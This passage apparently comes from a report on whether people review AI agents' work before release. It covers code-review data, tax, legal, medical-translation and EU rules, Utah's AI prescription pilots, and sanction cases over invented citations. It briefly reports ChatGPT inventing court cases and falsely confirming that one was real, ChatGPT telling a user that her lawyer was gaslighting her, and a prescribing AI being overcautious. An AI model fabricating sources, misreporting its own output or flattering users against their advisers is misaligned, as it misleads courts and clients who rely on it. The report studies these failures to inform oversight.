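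Programmers skipped reviews before agents became common, too. CodePulse's *Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%* (2026), a vendor's press release, reports that authors merged 68 percent of pull requests themselves in 2024 and 71 percent in 2025. On many teams a colleague approves a request before its author merges it, so these figures don't support CodePulse's conclusion that no other developer approved the merges. More worrying, 90 percent of requests over 1,000 lines had no formal review in 2025, up from 83 percent the year before.

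Private companies may be moving the same way. *The machine can't be held accountable. You still can*, an article in the newsletter pragmaticbuilder, cites two years of records that Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. Where AI use was high, 31.3 percent more code reached production with no review, and the median time in review rose by 441.5 percent. The article later refers to "the 31.3% of code merging without review", which treats the increase as a share. If 10 percent of code had previously gone unreviewed and the total stayed the same, the share would now be about 13 percent. If the total also grew by 31.3 percent, the share would not have changed.

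Changes spend more than five times as long in review as before, as one would expect if agents produce code faster than people can read it. A team in that position has a strong incentive to let some changes through unread.

### What AI companies report about their own work

The companies that build the agents may have gone furthest towards autonomy, because they have early access to the best models and staff who know how to use them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but "humans remain involved". *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), an article in the news outlet Decrypt, reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes.

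The 88 percent figure is compatible with Amplifying's finding that more than half of agents' merged requests had no reviewer, because steering an agent is separate from reviewing its code. A programmer can spend an hour telling an agent what to build and then merge the result unread, and a colleague might still review a change that the agent made without help. The 88 percent therefore supports Liang's argument that people will keep directing new work, but it doesn't show how much of the code anyone reads before release.

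OpenAI has published figures on its own agents in *Research acceleration* (2026). According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), the agents finished, without human help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models). Because success rates vary this much within one company, a single level of supervision for all agent work would be too strict for some tasks and too loose for others.

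### Tax, law and translation

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls by agents in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. Counting calls exaggerates the gap, however. If a coding agent makes 200 calls to finish a job and a tax agent makes 20 per return, one coding job counts as much as ten returns.

Anthropic suggests that agents may spread more slowly in law, medicine and finance because checking their work takes so much effort. But that effort does not always lead to caution. In the tax example, an accountant who caught few errors did best by filing the agent's returns unread when errors had minor consequences, and by working without the agent when the consequences were serious. Where checking is hard, some firms could therefore avoid agents while others release the agents' work unchecked.

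Tool calls can't show which of these is happening, because a return prepared by an agent looks the same in the data whether or not an accountant opened it afterwards. Anthropic cites a 2025 survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues, which found that deployed agents tended to be simple and supervised by humans. But a law firm partner who says in a survey that lawyers review every AI draft is describing the firm's policy, and may not know whether lawyers follow it at 11 p.m. before a deadline. A survey would be more useful if it asked how many minutes the last five reviews took and what they changed.

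Some vendors could answer part of the question from their own records. Phrase could count the segments its software confirmed automatically, and TaxGPT could compare the time an accountant spent on a return with the number of source documents they opened. Neither measure would show how carefully anyone read, but an accountant who approved a return without opening any source documents probably didn't check it against them.

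### Whether the approver read anything

Timing can sometimes show that a person did not read something, since nobody reads a 1,000-line change in ten seconds. It can't show that they did read it, because someone who leaves a prompt open for ten minutes may be thinking carefully or may be away from the desk. The median Codex request in Amplifying's data was merged 11 minutes after it opened, which left at most 11 minutes for review in that period, but the programmer may have read the code before opening the request.

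Outcomes are also ambiguous. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) hypothesized that merges and rejections don't reliably measure an agent's ability unless one also examines the review. A maintainer may reject correct code because a colleague has already fixed the bug, or merge faulty code because the tests passed. The study that Help Net Security describes follows code only until it is accepted, so it doesn't cover code that a team later had to remove or repair.

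Comments and edits are better evidence of reading. If a reviewer asks why a refund includes the shipping cost, they have read that part of the code. Silence is harder to interpret, because a careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong leaves the same record as one who never looked. This ambiguity will matter more as agents improve, because more reviews will end without a comment. To tell the two reviewers apart, a firm has to know about an error in advance, which again means planting one.

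## Rules on who must review and sign

A firm can plant errors in work to test whether its reviewers read it, but a court or tax authority usually sees only a finished document with a name on it. Lawmakers can require a person to examine the work, or they can hold someone responsible for it and leave the checking to that person.

Programmers need no licence in most countries, and no general law requires anyone to read their code before release. Businesses that handle card payments, however, must by contract follow PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard. It requires a review of custom-written code before release but allows an automated tool to do it. If people do the review, the code's author can't be the reviewer, and management must approve the change. Tax preparers, lawyers and medical translators work under stricter rules.

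### Tax practitioners

Professionals who represent US taxpayers before the IRS must follow Circular 230, a set of Treasury regulations. Penalties for breaking it range from censure to disbarment from practice before the IRS. On June 24, 2026, the IRS Office of Professional Responsibility, which enforces the circular, issued Alert 2026-19 on generative AI. The alert applies existing duties to AI and creates no new ones. *IRS Sets Introductory Guidelines on AI Use for Tax Professionals* (Bramwell, 2026) reprints it in full.

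The circular requires due diligence in preparing, approving and filing returns. According to the alert, practitioners must therefore thoroughly review everything AI has written before they deliver it to a client or submit it to the IRS. They must also verify the facts, citations and calculations. For written advice, they have to read the cited cases, which takes far longer than confirming that the cases exist.

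The alert makes no exception for errors with minor consequences or for reliable tools. An accountant whose agent copies wages correctly 999 times in 1,000 must review the wage line as thoroughly as a doubtful home office deduction. The circular is more flexible, because the diligence it requires depends on the circumstances, and the office calls its alert "introductory guidelines". A practitioner who checked only a sample of routine entries could argue that this was diligent, but that argument would contradict the alert, and the office that issued it decides whether to bring a case.

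The office also warns that relying on a system may be unreasonable if its logic is opaque. Nobody can fully trace how a language model reaches an answer, so a strict reading of this warning would rule out relying on any such model. The milder practical advice is that practitioners should treat AI-generated text as a draft.

The people who run a tax firm must take reasonable steps to ensure that it has adequate procedures. For AI, the alert lists staff training, monitoring of accuracy, vetting of outside tools and written records of these measures. But the IRS can discipline a firm's leaders under this provision only if they acted wilfully, recklessly or with gross incompetence, and only if there was a pattern of violations. A single unread return therefore puts only the accountant at risk of discipline. The partner may be at risk too if the firm's records show them that the accountant regularly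 approves forty returns in half an hour and they do nothing.

The circular's ban on unconscionable fees also affects reviewing. The alert warns practitioners against billing clients for time they did not spend and says they should pass on savings from AI. A firm that charges by the hour can still bill for a genuine review, so it has some financial reason to do one.

### Preparers and taxpayers outside the circular

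Circular 230 applies to lawyers, certified public accountants, enrolled agents (tax specialists licensed by the IRS) and two smaller groups. Many people who prepare returns for a living are in none of these groups. The IRS Office of Professional Responsibility's *Drawing the Line* (2026) explains that merely preparing returns, even for pay, is not "practice" before the agency. That position follows from *Loving v. IRS* (2014), in which a federal appeals court held that preparers do not represent taxpayers in the legal sense.

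If an accountant and an uncredentialed preparer use the same agent on identical returns, the circular's due diligence duty applies only to the accountant, unless the other preparer has joined a voluntary IRS programme whose members accept it. Other tax laws still require paid preparers to sign returns and penalise them for unreasonable positions. The difference in due diligence duties comes from a statute that lets the Treasury regulate "representatives", not from the cost of an error, which is the same for the client in both cases.

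The circular does not apply to taxpayers who use software to prepare their own returns either, but they must sign them. By signing Form 1040, they declare under penalty of perjury that they have examined the return and that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, it is true, correct and complete. They must examine the return even if they bought the software because they don't understand the rules.

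Taxpayers can rarely avoid a penalty by blaming their tax software. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court refused to excuse a taxpayer who said TurboTax had caused the errors, reasoning that such software is only as good as the information people enter. Reasonable reliance on a competent professional can excuse a penalty, however, so a client who hires an accountant is paying partly for the right to rely on the accountant's check.

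In its internal manual, the IRS now also tells its own employees that they should not use generative AI to make binding determinations, according to TaxProf Blog's *IRS Adopts Generative Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026).

### How much a lawyer must verify

The American Bar Association (ABA) publishes model rules of conduct, which each US state adapts into its own binding rules. The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how the model rules apply to generative AI. Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* notes that the opinion is not binding but is a useful guide to lawyers' binding duties.

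Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In its example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of long contracts need not read every contract if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries against a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. The decision models support this approach, since the lawyer estimates the error rate before deciding how much to check.

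The size of the test matters, though, because a perfect result on 50 contracts is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6 percent, or about 116 wrong summaries in a set of 2,000. That rate may be tolerable if the lawyer only wants to know which contracts to read more closely, but accepting it would be reckless if one overlooked clause could cause a merger to fail.

Commentary in the National Law Review objects to another part of the opinion, under which a lawyer's past experience with a tool can justify less review. The opinion itself describes generative AI as changing rapidly, so last week's experience may be a poor guide to today's version. This is a good objection to relying on a general impression, but a weaker one to relying on tests, because a law firm could run its 50 contracts through the tool again after every update.

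For court filings, however, the opinion always requires a lawyer to review AI's work, including the legal analysis and citations, and correct any errors before submitting it. The opinion also bars lawyers from delegating tasks that call for professional judgment to AI.

Opinion 512 also draws on the duty to supervise non-lawyers. Under Model Rule 5.3, managers and supervisors must make reasonable efforts to ensure that non-lawyers' work meets professional standards. In 2012 the ABA changed the rule's title from "Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Nonlawyer Assistance", which covers outside services more naturally. Lawyers do not redo everything a paralegal does, so comparing AI to a paralegal supports selective checking. The comparison works less well for errors a paralegal is unlikely to make. A paralegal may misread a decision but will seldom invent one, so a supervisor used to looking for human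 mistakes may not look for invented decisions.

### What a signature on a court filing means

In US federal civil cases, Rule 11 requires a lawyer, or a party who has no lawyer, to sign every filing. Whoever presents the filing certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", its legal arguments are warranted and its factual claims have or are likely to have support.

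In *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989), the Supreme Court said that the signing lawyer cannot leave it to a partner or a trusted subordinate to decide whether a filing is sound. By signing, the lawyer also tells the court that they have applied their own judgment. Later amendments made law firms share responsibility for violations in most cases, but the signer's own duty remains. The signer probably cannot rely on an AI system's output alone either, since even a trusted partner's word is not enough.

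This partly closes the gap between signing and reading in Hydari and Muzaffar's theory. A lawyer who signs an unread draft has broken Rule 11 even if every citation turns out to be right. In practice, nobody would notice, because an accurate brief gives neither the judge nor the other side a reason to ask how anyone checked it. Penalties therefore fall almost entirely on filings with visible mistakes, such as the invented cases for which judges have sanctioned lawyers.

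"Reasonable under the circumstances" also does not specify how thorough the check has to be. Florida's requirement to verify both existence and accuracy is more specific.

### Who may practise law

US states prohibit people without a licence from practising law, which also restricts products that work without a lawyer. In 1999, for example, a federal judge blocked sales in Texas of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that helped people fill in legal forms. Within months, the state legislature exempted software that clearly and conspicuously tells users it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court lifted the order.

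Neither the ban nor the exemption required anyone to check a form. The judge's order would have stopped sales regardless of the program's quality, and the new law protected even a poor program if it carried a clear disclaimer. The insurer Nippon Life has since raised the issue of unauthorised practice in a suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT.

A ban on unlicensed practice can lead to supervision indirectly. A vendor that can't sell to the public may sell to law firms instead, where lawyers have a duty under their licences to review the software's output. How much of it they read depends on that duty, not on the ban.

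### Translations that a qualified person must review

US health regulations contain one of the clearest review requirements for machine output. Under section 92.201 of title 45, set out in eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, a qualified human translator must review a machine translation in any of three situations:

- the text is critical to the rights, benefits or meaningful access of a person with limited English
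- accuracy is essential
- the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

The section applies to health programmes subject to the Affordable Care Act's ban on discrimination, which covers most providers that take federal money. The section was still in the government's continuously updated online edition of the regulations on July 20, 2026.

A hospital can therefore publish a machine translation of its parking directions without human review, but not one of its surgical consent form. Slator's *US Health Agency Set to Mandate Machine Translation Post-Editing for 'Critical Text'* gives the health department's reasons for proposing the requirement. The department accepted that the technology had improved, but pointed to the possible consequences of a mistake and to studies that had found error rates too high for use in practice. Mistakes can still do as much harm as they could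 then. However, the studies predate today's models, and the regulation has no mechanism for relaxing the requirement as translation improves.

The provider is responsible for meeting this requirement, and the translator does not sign anything. The rule does not explicitly require the review to come before the patient receives the text, though a later review would hardly serve the purpose. It also requires a translator to review the text but does not mention corrections, whereas an earlier version that Slator quotes required the translator to edit the translation "as needed". A provider that ignored the translator's corrections would probably still violate the separate requirement that its language services be accurate.

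No such law covers most commercial translation. ISO 18587, the post-editing standard, binds a translation firm only if the firm promises a client to follow it or seeks certification. The 2017 edition still applies while ISO revises it. ISO's general translation standard, ISO 17100, requires a second person to compare a human translation with its source. In post-editing, the post-editor makes that comparison, so a machine-translated text may have only one bilingual reader.

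A client can also agree to light post-editing, accepting clumsy sentences for a lower price. This makes sense for an internal memo, where the client is the one who suffers from any errors. It works less well if the reader is a customer with no say in the contract.

US immigration authorities instead require a named person to certify translations. Anyone who submits a foreign-language document must attach an English translation that the translator has certified as complete and accurate, along with a statement that the translator is competent. The rule does not mention machine translation, so someone could run a birth certificate through a translation program and certify the result, but the certification would be honest only if that person had checked it against the original.

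### Decisions "based solely" on automated processing

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A bank's refusal of a loan is a typical example. Most professional software falls outside the article because producing a pull request or a translated manual does not normally involve a decision about a person.

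Under guidance that European regulators adopted in 2018, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 just by having an employee click "approve". Human involvement counts only if it is meaningful, which requires a reviewer who considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. The preparer who clicks through forty returns in half an hour would probably fail this test if the clicks decided people's benefits.

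Courts have applied the article similarly. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber over the deactivation of several drivers' accounts, finding the human role little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even if a loan officer is involved at the end.

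Under Article 22's exceptions, organisations may automate a decision fully if it is necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents or a law allows it. In the first two cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and contest the result. These requests reveal only errors that people notice, and a customer who gets slightly too little credit may never find out.

German tax offices use the exception for laws. Since 2017 they have been able to issue an assessment without an official examining the return, unless something in the case calls for it. A taxpayer can bring in an official by writing in a free-text field, and the law requires the offices to select enough cases at random for a full examination. A return that a taxpayer prepares with software can therefore become a binding tax bill without any professional reading it. But the assessments follow fixed rules, and taxpayers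 can appeal them.

### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act regulates systems by their purpose and reserves its strictest duties for "high-risk" ones. Article 14 requires developers to design those systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

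The Act does not require a person to examine each output. It comes close only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For other high-risk systems, Article 14 ensures that a person can intervene but, like the levels of autonomy, does not show that anyone will.

These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

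Few tools for the four professions will count as high-risk even then. The Act lists research tools that help a judge interpret and apply the law, but not the same tools when lawyers use them. This fits a concern with how much harm an error can do, since opponents and judges have a chance to catch a lawyer's mistake, while a judge's mistake stands until someone appeals.

The Act also exempts listed systems that pose no significant risk because they do only a narrow procedural task, improve finished human work, or prepare for a human assessment. The preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparation. A translation can decide a case, even though the exemption treats such work as having little effect on what follows. If software drops the "not" from a witness statement, even a careful judge who can't read the original may assess the wrong evidence. Johnson and colleagues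 made the same point about computers that filter a person's options. The exemption is safer than it sounds only if somebody checks whether preparatory output affects the assessment.

### Utah's permits for AI prescriptions

Utah is testing how to move from supervised assistance to autonomous operation in steps. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) explains that the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive specific rules so that companies can test AI under monitoring. In October 2026, the company Nolla Health began letting its AI write first-time acne prescriptions under such a waiver. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

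*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription the AI writes before it takes effect. Autonomous operation begins with the 101st patient, when prescriptions start taking effect before a physician reviews them. A physician still reviews each decision afterwards until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

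If the physician finds no mistakes in 100 patients' prescriptions, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, even assuming the physician notices every mistake. If reviewers caught only 44 percent of mistakes, like the translators who had no highlights, the rate could be nearly 7 percent. Finding no mistakes over 500 patients would lower these limits to 0.6 and 1.4 percent. Such rates may be acceptable for an acne cream, but they would not be for a drug whose helpful and harmful doses are close together.

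Utah relaxes the requirement that a licensed person decide, but it preserves the patient's right to sue and moves accountability to the company, Nolla. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), which lasts 12 months, bars Nolla's terms of service from disclaiming or limiting the company's legal liability for physical, medical or legal harm resulting from the AI's output. The state adds that the permit is not an endorsement.

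Under an earlier state permit, the company Doctronic has used AI since January 2026 to renew existing prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a physician had to verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. After that, reviewers check a random sample of about 10 percent. Sampling at that rate can miss rare dangers. If 10 of 10,000 renewals were dangerous, the sample would have about a 35 percent chance of including none of them.

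The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires monthly figures on how often physicians agree with the AI, reported separately for renewals it grants and renewals it refuses. Under the general guidance in the department's *Regulatory Relief Process*, companies should also publish the results that triggered each new phase and compare how often the AI disagrees with human reviewers to how often those reviewers disagree with each other.

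The comparison makes sense because professionals often disagree with each other, as METR's maintainers did over human-written code. In early data that the State of Utah presented from the Doctronic pilot, clinicians agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The system tended to be overcautious, and most disagreements involved mild risks. But if the clinicians saw the AI's decision before making their own, automation bias would increase their agreement with it, so the test is much stronger if they decide first.

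On April 20, 2026, Utah's Medical Licensing Board strongly recommended suspending the Doctronic pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*. The state has since tightened that pilot by adding outside validation of the data and removing one drug from the list. It has also approved more pilots, including three listed in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that cover acne prescriptions, refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy.

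### A law firm built around AI

England has gone less far with Garfield AI, which the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised in 2025 as the first law firm to provide its services through AI. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts through the small claims court, which handles most claims up to £10,000. It needed authorisation because English law lets only authorised people and firms conduct litigation, although anyone may give general legal advice.

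The software drafts letters and court documents but takes each step only after the client approves it. It does not propose case law, where the regulator considered the risk of invented material high. Named solicitors remain accountable for the system's output.

The client must approve each step, so the arrangement is supervised assistance as long as clients read what they approve. A plumber who is owed £800 can tell whether the invoice's amount and date are right, but probably not whether the claim is legally sound. Leaving out case law removes the errors that such a client would be least able to find. It also makes the product less useful in disputes over what the law says, but that is a reasonable trade-off in a court for small, mostly routine debts.

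### Whether the rules require reading or only a name

| Rule | Who answers | Must a person examine the output before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Circular 230, as Alert 2026-19 applies it | The practitioner | Yes, all of it |
| Form 1040 | The taxpayer | Yes, by the taxpayer's own declaration |
| Rule 11 | The signing lawyer, usually with the firm | Yes, but only as thoroughly as is reasonable |
| US health translation rule | The healthcare provider | A qualified translator must review critical text, at an unspecified time |
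| GDPR Article 22 | The organisation that decides | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The developer and the organisation using the system | Not usually, but someone must be able to intervene |
| Utah's acne permit | The company | For the first 100 patients |
| Garfield AI's authorisation | Named solicitors | The client must approve each step |

Most of these rules require an examination, not just someone to blame, but without defining how good the examination must be. None sets a minimum catch rate, so a translator who finds 44 percent of the serious errors in a consent form has reviewed it, and so has one who finds 90 percent. The review itself gets the closest scrutiny under Article 22, but the test is whether the reviewer had real influence, which a careless reviewer can have too.

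A regulator could ask a firm for the results of tests with planted errors, or for a sample of finished work that a second person has reviewed without seeing the first review. Both would be expensive for a two-person tax office. Utah can demand detailed data partly because each permit covers one company and one narrow task.

### How far error cost explains the differences

Many of the distinctions within a single set of rules depend on how much harm an error could do, with stricter checks required where the possible harm is greater. The health regulation treats consent forms differently from parking directions, Opinion 512 is stricter about court filings than about contract summaries, and Utah began with skin creams and repeat prescriptions.

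History explains the differences between professions better than potential harm does. Lawyers and accountants had licences long before software existed, and regulators have applied the duties that came with those licences to AI. Potential harm doesn't explain why a programmer needs no licence to write hospital software, even though a bug in it can hurt more people than an error in a tax return. Nor does it explain why an uncredentialed tax preparer is exempt from a duty that applies to accountants, or why bans on the unlicensed practice of law treat a parking fine and a custody dispute alike.

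The rules also depend on whether the person who bears the loss can check the work. A patient who can't read English can't compare a translated consent form with the original, and a judge relies on lawyers to cite the law honestly. In Catalini and colleagues' model, firms have too little reason to check when the harm falls on others, as it does in these cases. By contrast, a company that orders light post-editing for its own memos has chosen the risk itself, and no regulator intervenes.

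Few of these rules require less checking as the error rate falls. Opinion 512 and Utah's permits allow less checking after good results, but Alert 2026-19 does not. If an agent improves from 2 percent of returns wrong to 0.2 percent, an accountant who catches 80 percent of errors will find one in every 625 returns instead of one in every 62.5. The alert still requires a thorough review of all 625, and people start to miss errors when errors are that rare.

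## Cases in which unchecked output caused harm

Careless review usually goes unnoticed until someone outside the firm finds an error. Public US court records contain many examples, because opposing parties have good reason to check every citation and judges explain their penalties in writing.

### Mata v. Avianca

The UNC Law Library calls Mata v. Avianca (2023) the first high-profile case of a lawyer citing decisions that an AI had invented. Roberto Mata had sued the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart, and the airline replied that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the time limit and to supply supporting cases. The lawyers' submission included at least six nonexistent cases, with quotations, according to Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions.

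Schwartz could not practise in that court, so a colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the brief without reading any of the cases. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the reply was yes. This check was worthless because the same model had generated the fictitious case. Both lawyers nominally reviewed the brief, but neither looked up the citations.

In Mata v. Avianca, two lawyers for the plaintiff cited cases that ChatGPT had invented. When Avianca's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases, the two continued to defend them and submitted supposed copies of the decisions, also written by ChatGPT. Judge Kevin Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool for assistance, but he punished the lawyers for failing to ensure that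 their filings were accurate and for continuing to defend the cases after they had reason to doubt them. He also dismissed Mata's suit because it was filed too late, a result the invented cases had only delayed.

### What the database counts

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started a database of hallucinations in legal filings in 2025 to find out how common they were. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it held 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, and 2,334 by late November.

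Most of the US entries involve people without lawyers. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the list in October 2026 and counted 1,492 US entries, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 through mid-October.

An entry doesn't always mean a penalty, since some courts only issued a warning. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, and a few in which AI use was only suspected. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 lawyer entries and a dollar figure in 158, with a median of $3,000.

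The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376. Charlotin largely credits better AI tools, and he told Robert that there are not that many cases, all things considered. Part of the fall may disappear as he finds more decisions. The database grew by 150 decisions in the six weeks to late November but listed only 117 from the fourth quarter, so some of the additions were probably older. Better tools may also make fewer errors that a quick search would expose but still make subtler ones that opponents would catch less often, such as citing a real case that does not support the argument.

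*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, a Stanford study by Pfefferkorn, examines the lawyers in 114 US cases up to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices were solo practices, and another 40 percent had 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyers represented the plaintiff in 56 percent of the cases and the defendant in 31 percent. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of them, but six involved products from Westlaw, which sells to lawyers.

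These figures cover only the firms that were caught. They would show that small firms are more careless only if firms of every size filed AI-assisted briefs in proportion to their share of the cases, and nobody has counted those briefs. A large firm may also have staff who check every citation before filing, so the same AI error never reaches a judge.

Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs US lawyers have filed in total. The 587 entries would be about one in 170 if lawyers have filed 100,000, or one in 17,000 if they have filed ten million. The database also can't include briefs that lawyers filed without checking and that turned out to be correct. It therefore shows what happens to some lawyers who skip the check, but not how risky skipping it is.

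Fewer cases are documented in other professions. Customers who can't read a manual in its original language are unlikely to notice mistakes in the translation, and software companies seldom disclose which of their bugs came from code that nobody read.

### An Oregon lawyer who says he never saw the briefs

The database's largest US penalty involving lawyers comes from Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, a family dispute over an Oregon winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes three briefs, filed over five months, containing 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations. After the fakes were discovered, the plaintiffs' lawyers gave no explanation and offered to file a correction only if the defendants sought sanctions. They also deleted invented cases but kept the statements of law those cases had been cited to support, which the judge called a coverup.

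In December 2025 Judge Mark Clarke struck out the briefs, dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for good and fined the lead lawyer, Stephen Brigandi, $15,500. That sum matches the rates set by Oregon's state appeals court, which are $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each invented quotation. In March 2026 the judge also awarded the defendants $94,704.38 in legal fees. According to Vaquill (2026), Brigandi owes 85 percent and Timothy Murphy owes the other 15 percent, or $14,205.66.

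Brigandi was a California lawyer with permission to appear in this one case, and Murphy was the local lawyer working with him. Murphy told a reporter that he understood the sanctions but had not written, reviewed, researched or signed the briefs, according to the ABA Journal. His account is close to the court's complaint about him. Mealey's *Fake Citations Lead To $15,500 Sanction, $94,700 In Costs And Fees* (2026) reports that the judge found Murphy's failure to participate meaningfully had allowed Brigandi to file the fake citations.

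The defendants said that the client, Couvrette, had probably used AI to draft the briefs, and the judge noted that neither she nor Brigandi offered evidence to the contrary. If she did, three people could have looked up the citations, and each may have assumed that someone else had. Couvrette lost her case and told the same reporter that she planned to appeal.

### Whether fines make checking worthwhile

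The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, fined two lawyers $15,000 each in March 2026 in Whiting v. City of Athens, a dispute about a fireworks show. Their briefs contained more than two dozen citations that were wrong, misrepresented or invented. ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) reports that the lawyers must also pay the other side's legal fees for the appeal and twice its costs. The court did not say that AI had produced the citations. It held that lawyers must personally read and verify whatever they cite, regardless of its source. It also said that smaller fines had failed to stop similar cases.

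The size of the fines may explain this. At $200 an hour, confirming that the 30 cases cited in the earlier example exist would cost $50, and reading them all closely would cost $2,000. If the only risk is the median penalty of $3,000, confirming that the cases exist is worthwhile when the chance of a penalty is above one in 60. If the risk is the Oregon total of $110,204, a chance of one in 2,200 is enough. Close reading to avoid a $3,000 penalty is justified only if the chance is above two in three. Fines of the usual size therefore give lawyers a reason to confirm that cases exist but very little reason to read them. Lawyers have other reasons to check their citations, including their reputations and the wish to win, and suspension can cost far more than a fine.

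Courts also base penalties partly on how lawyers respond after someone finds the error. In Fletcher v. Experian, the Fifth Circuit fined a lawyer $2,500 in February 2026 and wrote that it would probably have imposed less had she been more forthcoming. In June, in Lnu v. Blanche, the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. It said they might have received a lighter sanction if they had admitted the error early and apologised.

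William Ghiorso filed a brief with at least 15 false citations and nine invented quotations, for which he owed at least $16,500 under Oregon's schedule of fines. The state appeals court limited the fine to $10,000 because he had adopted new ways of checking his work, according to ComplexDiscovery. Because courts give so much weight to honesty and later reforms, the size of a penalty is a poor guide to how badly someone reviewed a brief.

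### Deloitte's refund in Australia

Outside the courts, the discovery of errors depends more on chance. In 2025 the Australian government published a review of the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. It had hired the consulting firm Deloitte to write the review for about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the review cited a nonexistent book attributed to a colleague of his. He found about 20 errors in all, including an invented quotation from a court judgment.

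Deloitte issued a corrected version of the review in October 2025 and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The new version disclosed that Deloitte staff had used a language model, and it omitted 14 of the original 141 references. The government department that commissioned the review said that its substance and recommendations had not changed.

References let a reader test a report's findings without redoing the research, and are accountability assets in Hydari and Muzaffar's sense. Some of the references in this report were fake and would have misled anyone who relied on them, though the recommendations may well have been sound. Deloitte and the department both had the report before publication, but the errors came out because Rudge, an outsider, happened to know a colleague's publications. Deloitte refunded part of the price, and the department paid nothing for Rudge's checking.

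### Taxpayers who blamed their software

The US Tax Court has usually left the loss with the person who signed the return. Bunney, the TurboTax case from 2000, is one example. In another, Lam v. Commissioner (2010), a couple blamed the same program for their mistakes and compared themselves to Timothy Geithner, then the Treasury secretary, who had made errors on his own returns while using it. The court upheld the penalty because the couple's errors did not come from a flaw in the program.

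In Olsen v. Commissioner (2011), the court excused the penalty for a taxpayer who made a data-entry mistake while dealing with an unfamiliar form, because it accepted that this was an isolated slip by someone who had tried to get the return right. Software users who take reasonable care can therefore be excused the penalty for their own mistakes. The accuracy penalty is normally 20 percent of the underpaid tax, so a taxpayer who underpaid by $5,000 and defends successfully saves $1,000 but still owes the $5,000.

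The reasoning in Bunney and Lam fits agents less well. Both courts assumed that a person enters the figures and the program calculates from them. If an agent takes the wrong wage from a W-2, the software, not the taxpayer, has made the input error. A court could still uphold the penalty, since the taxpayer could have checked the wage against the W-2 before signing. A court would find it harder to penalize someone with no tax training for an agent's error in working out a complicated deduction.

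### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024 and agreed not to pursue it again. A year later she wanted to reopen the case, but her lawyer explained that she could not. According to the complaint Nippon Life (2026) filed in March, she gave his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which a judge denied in February 2025.

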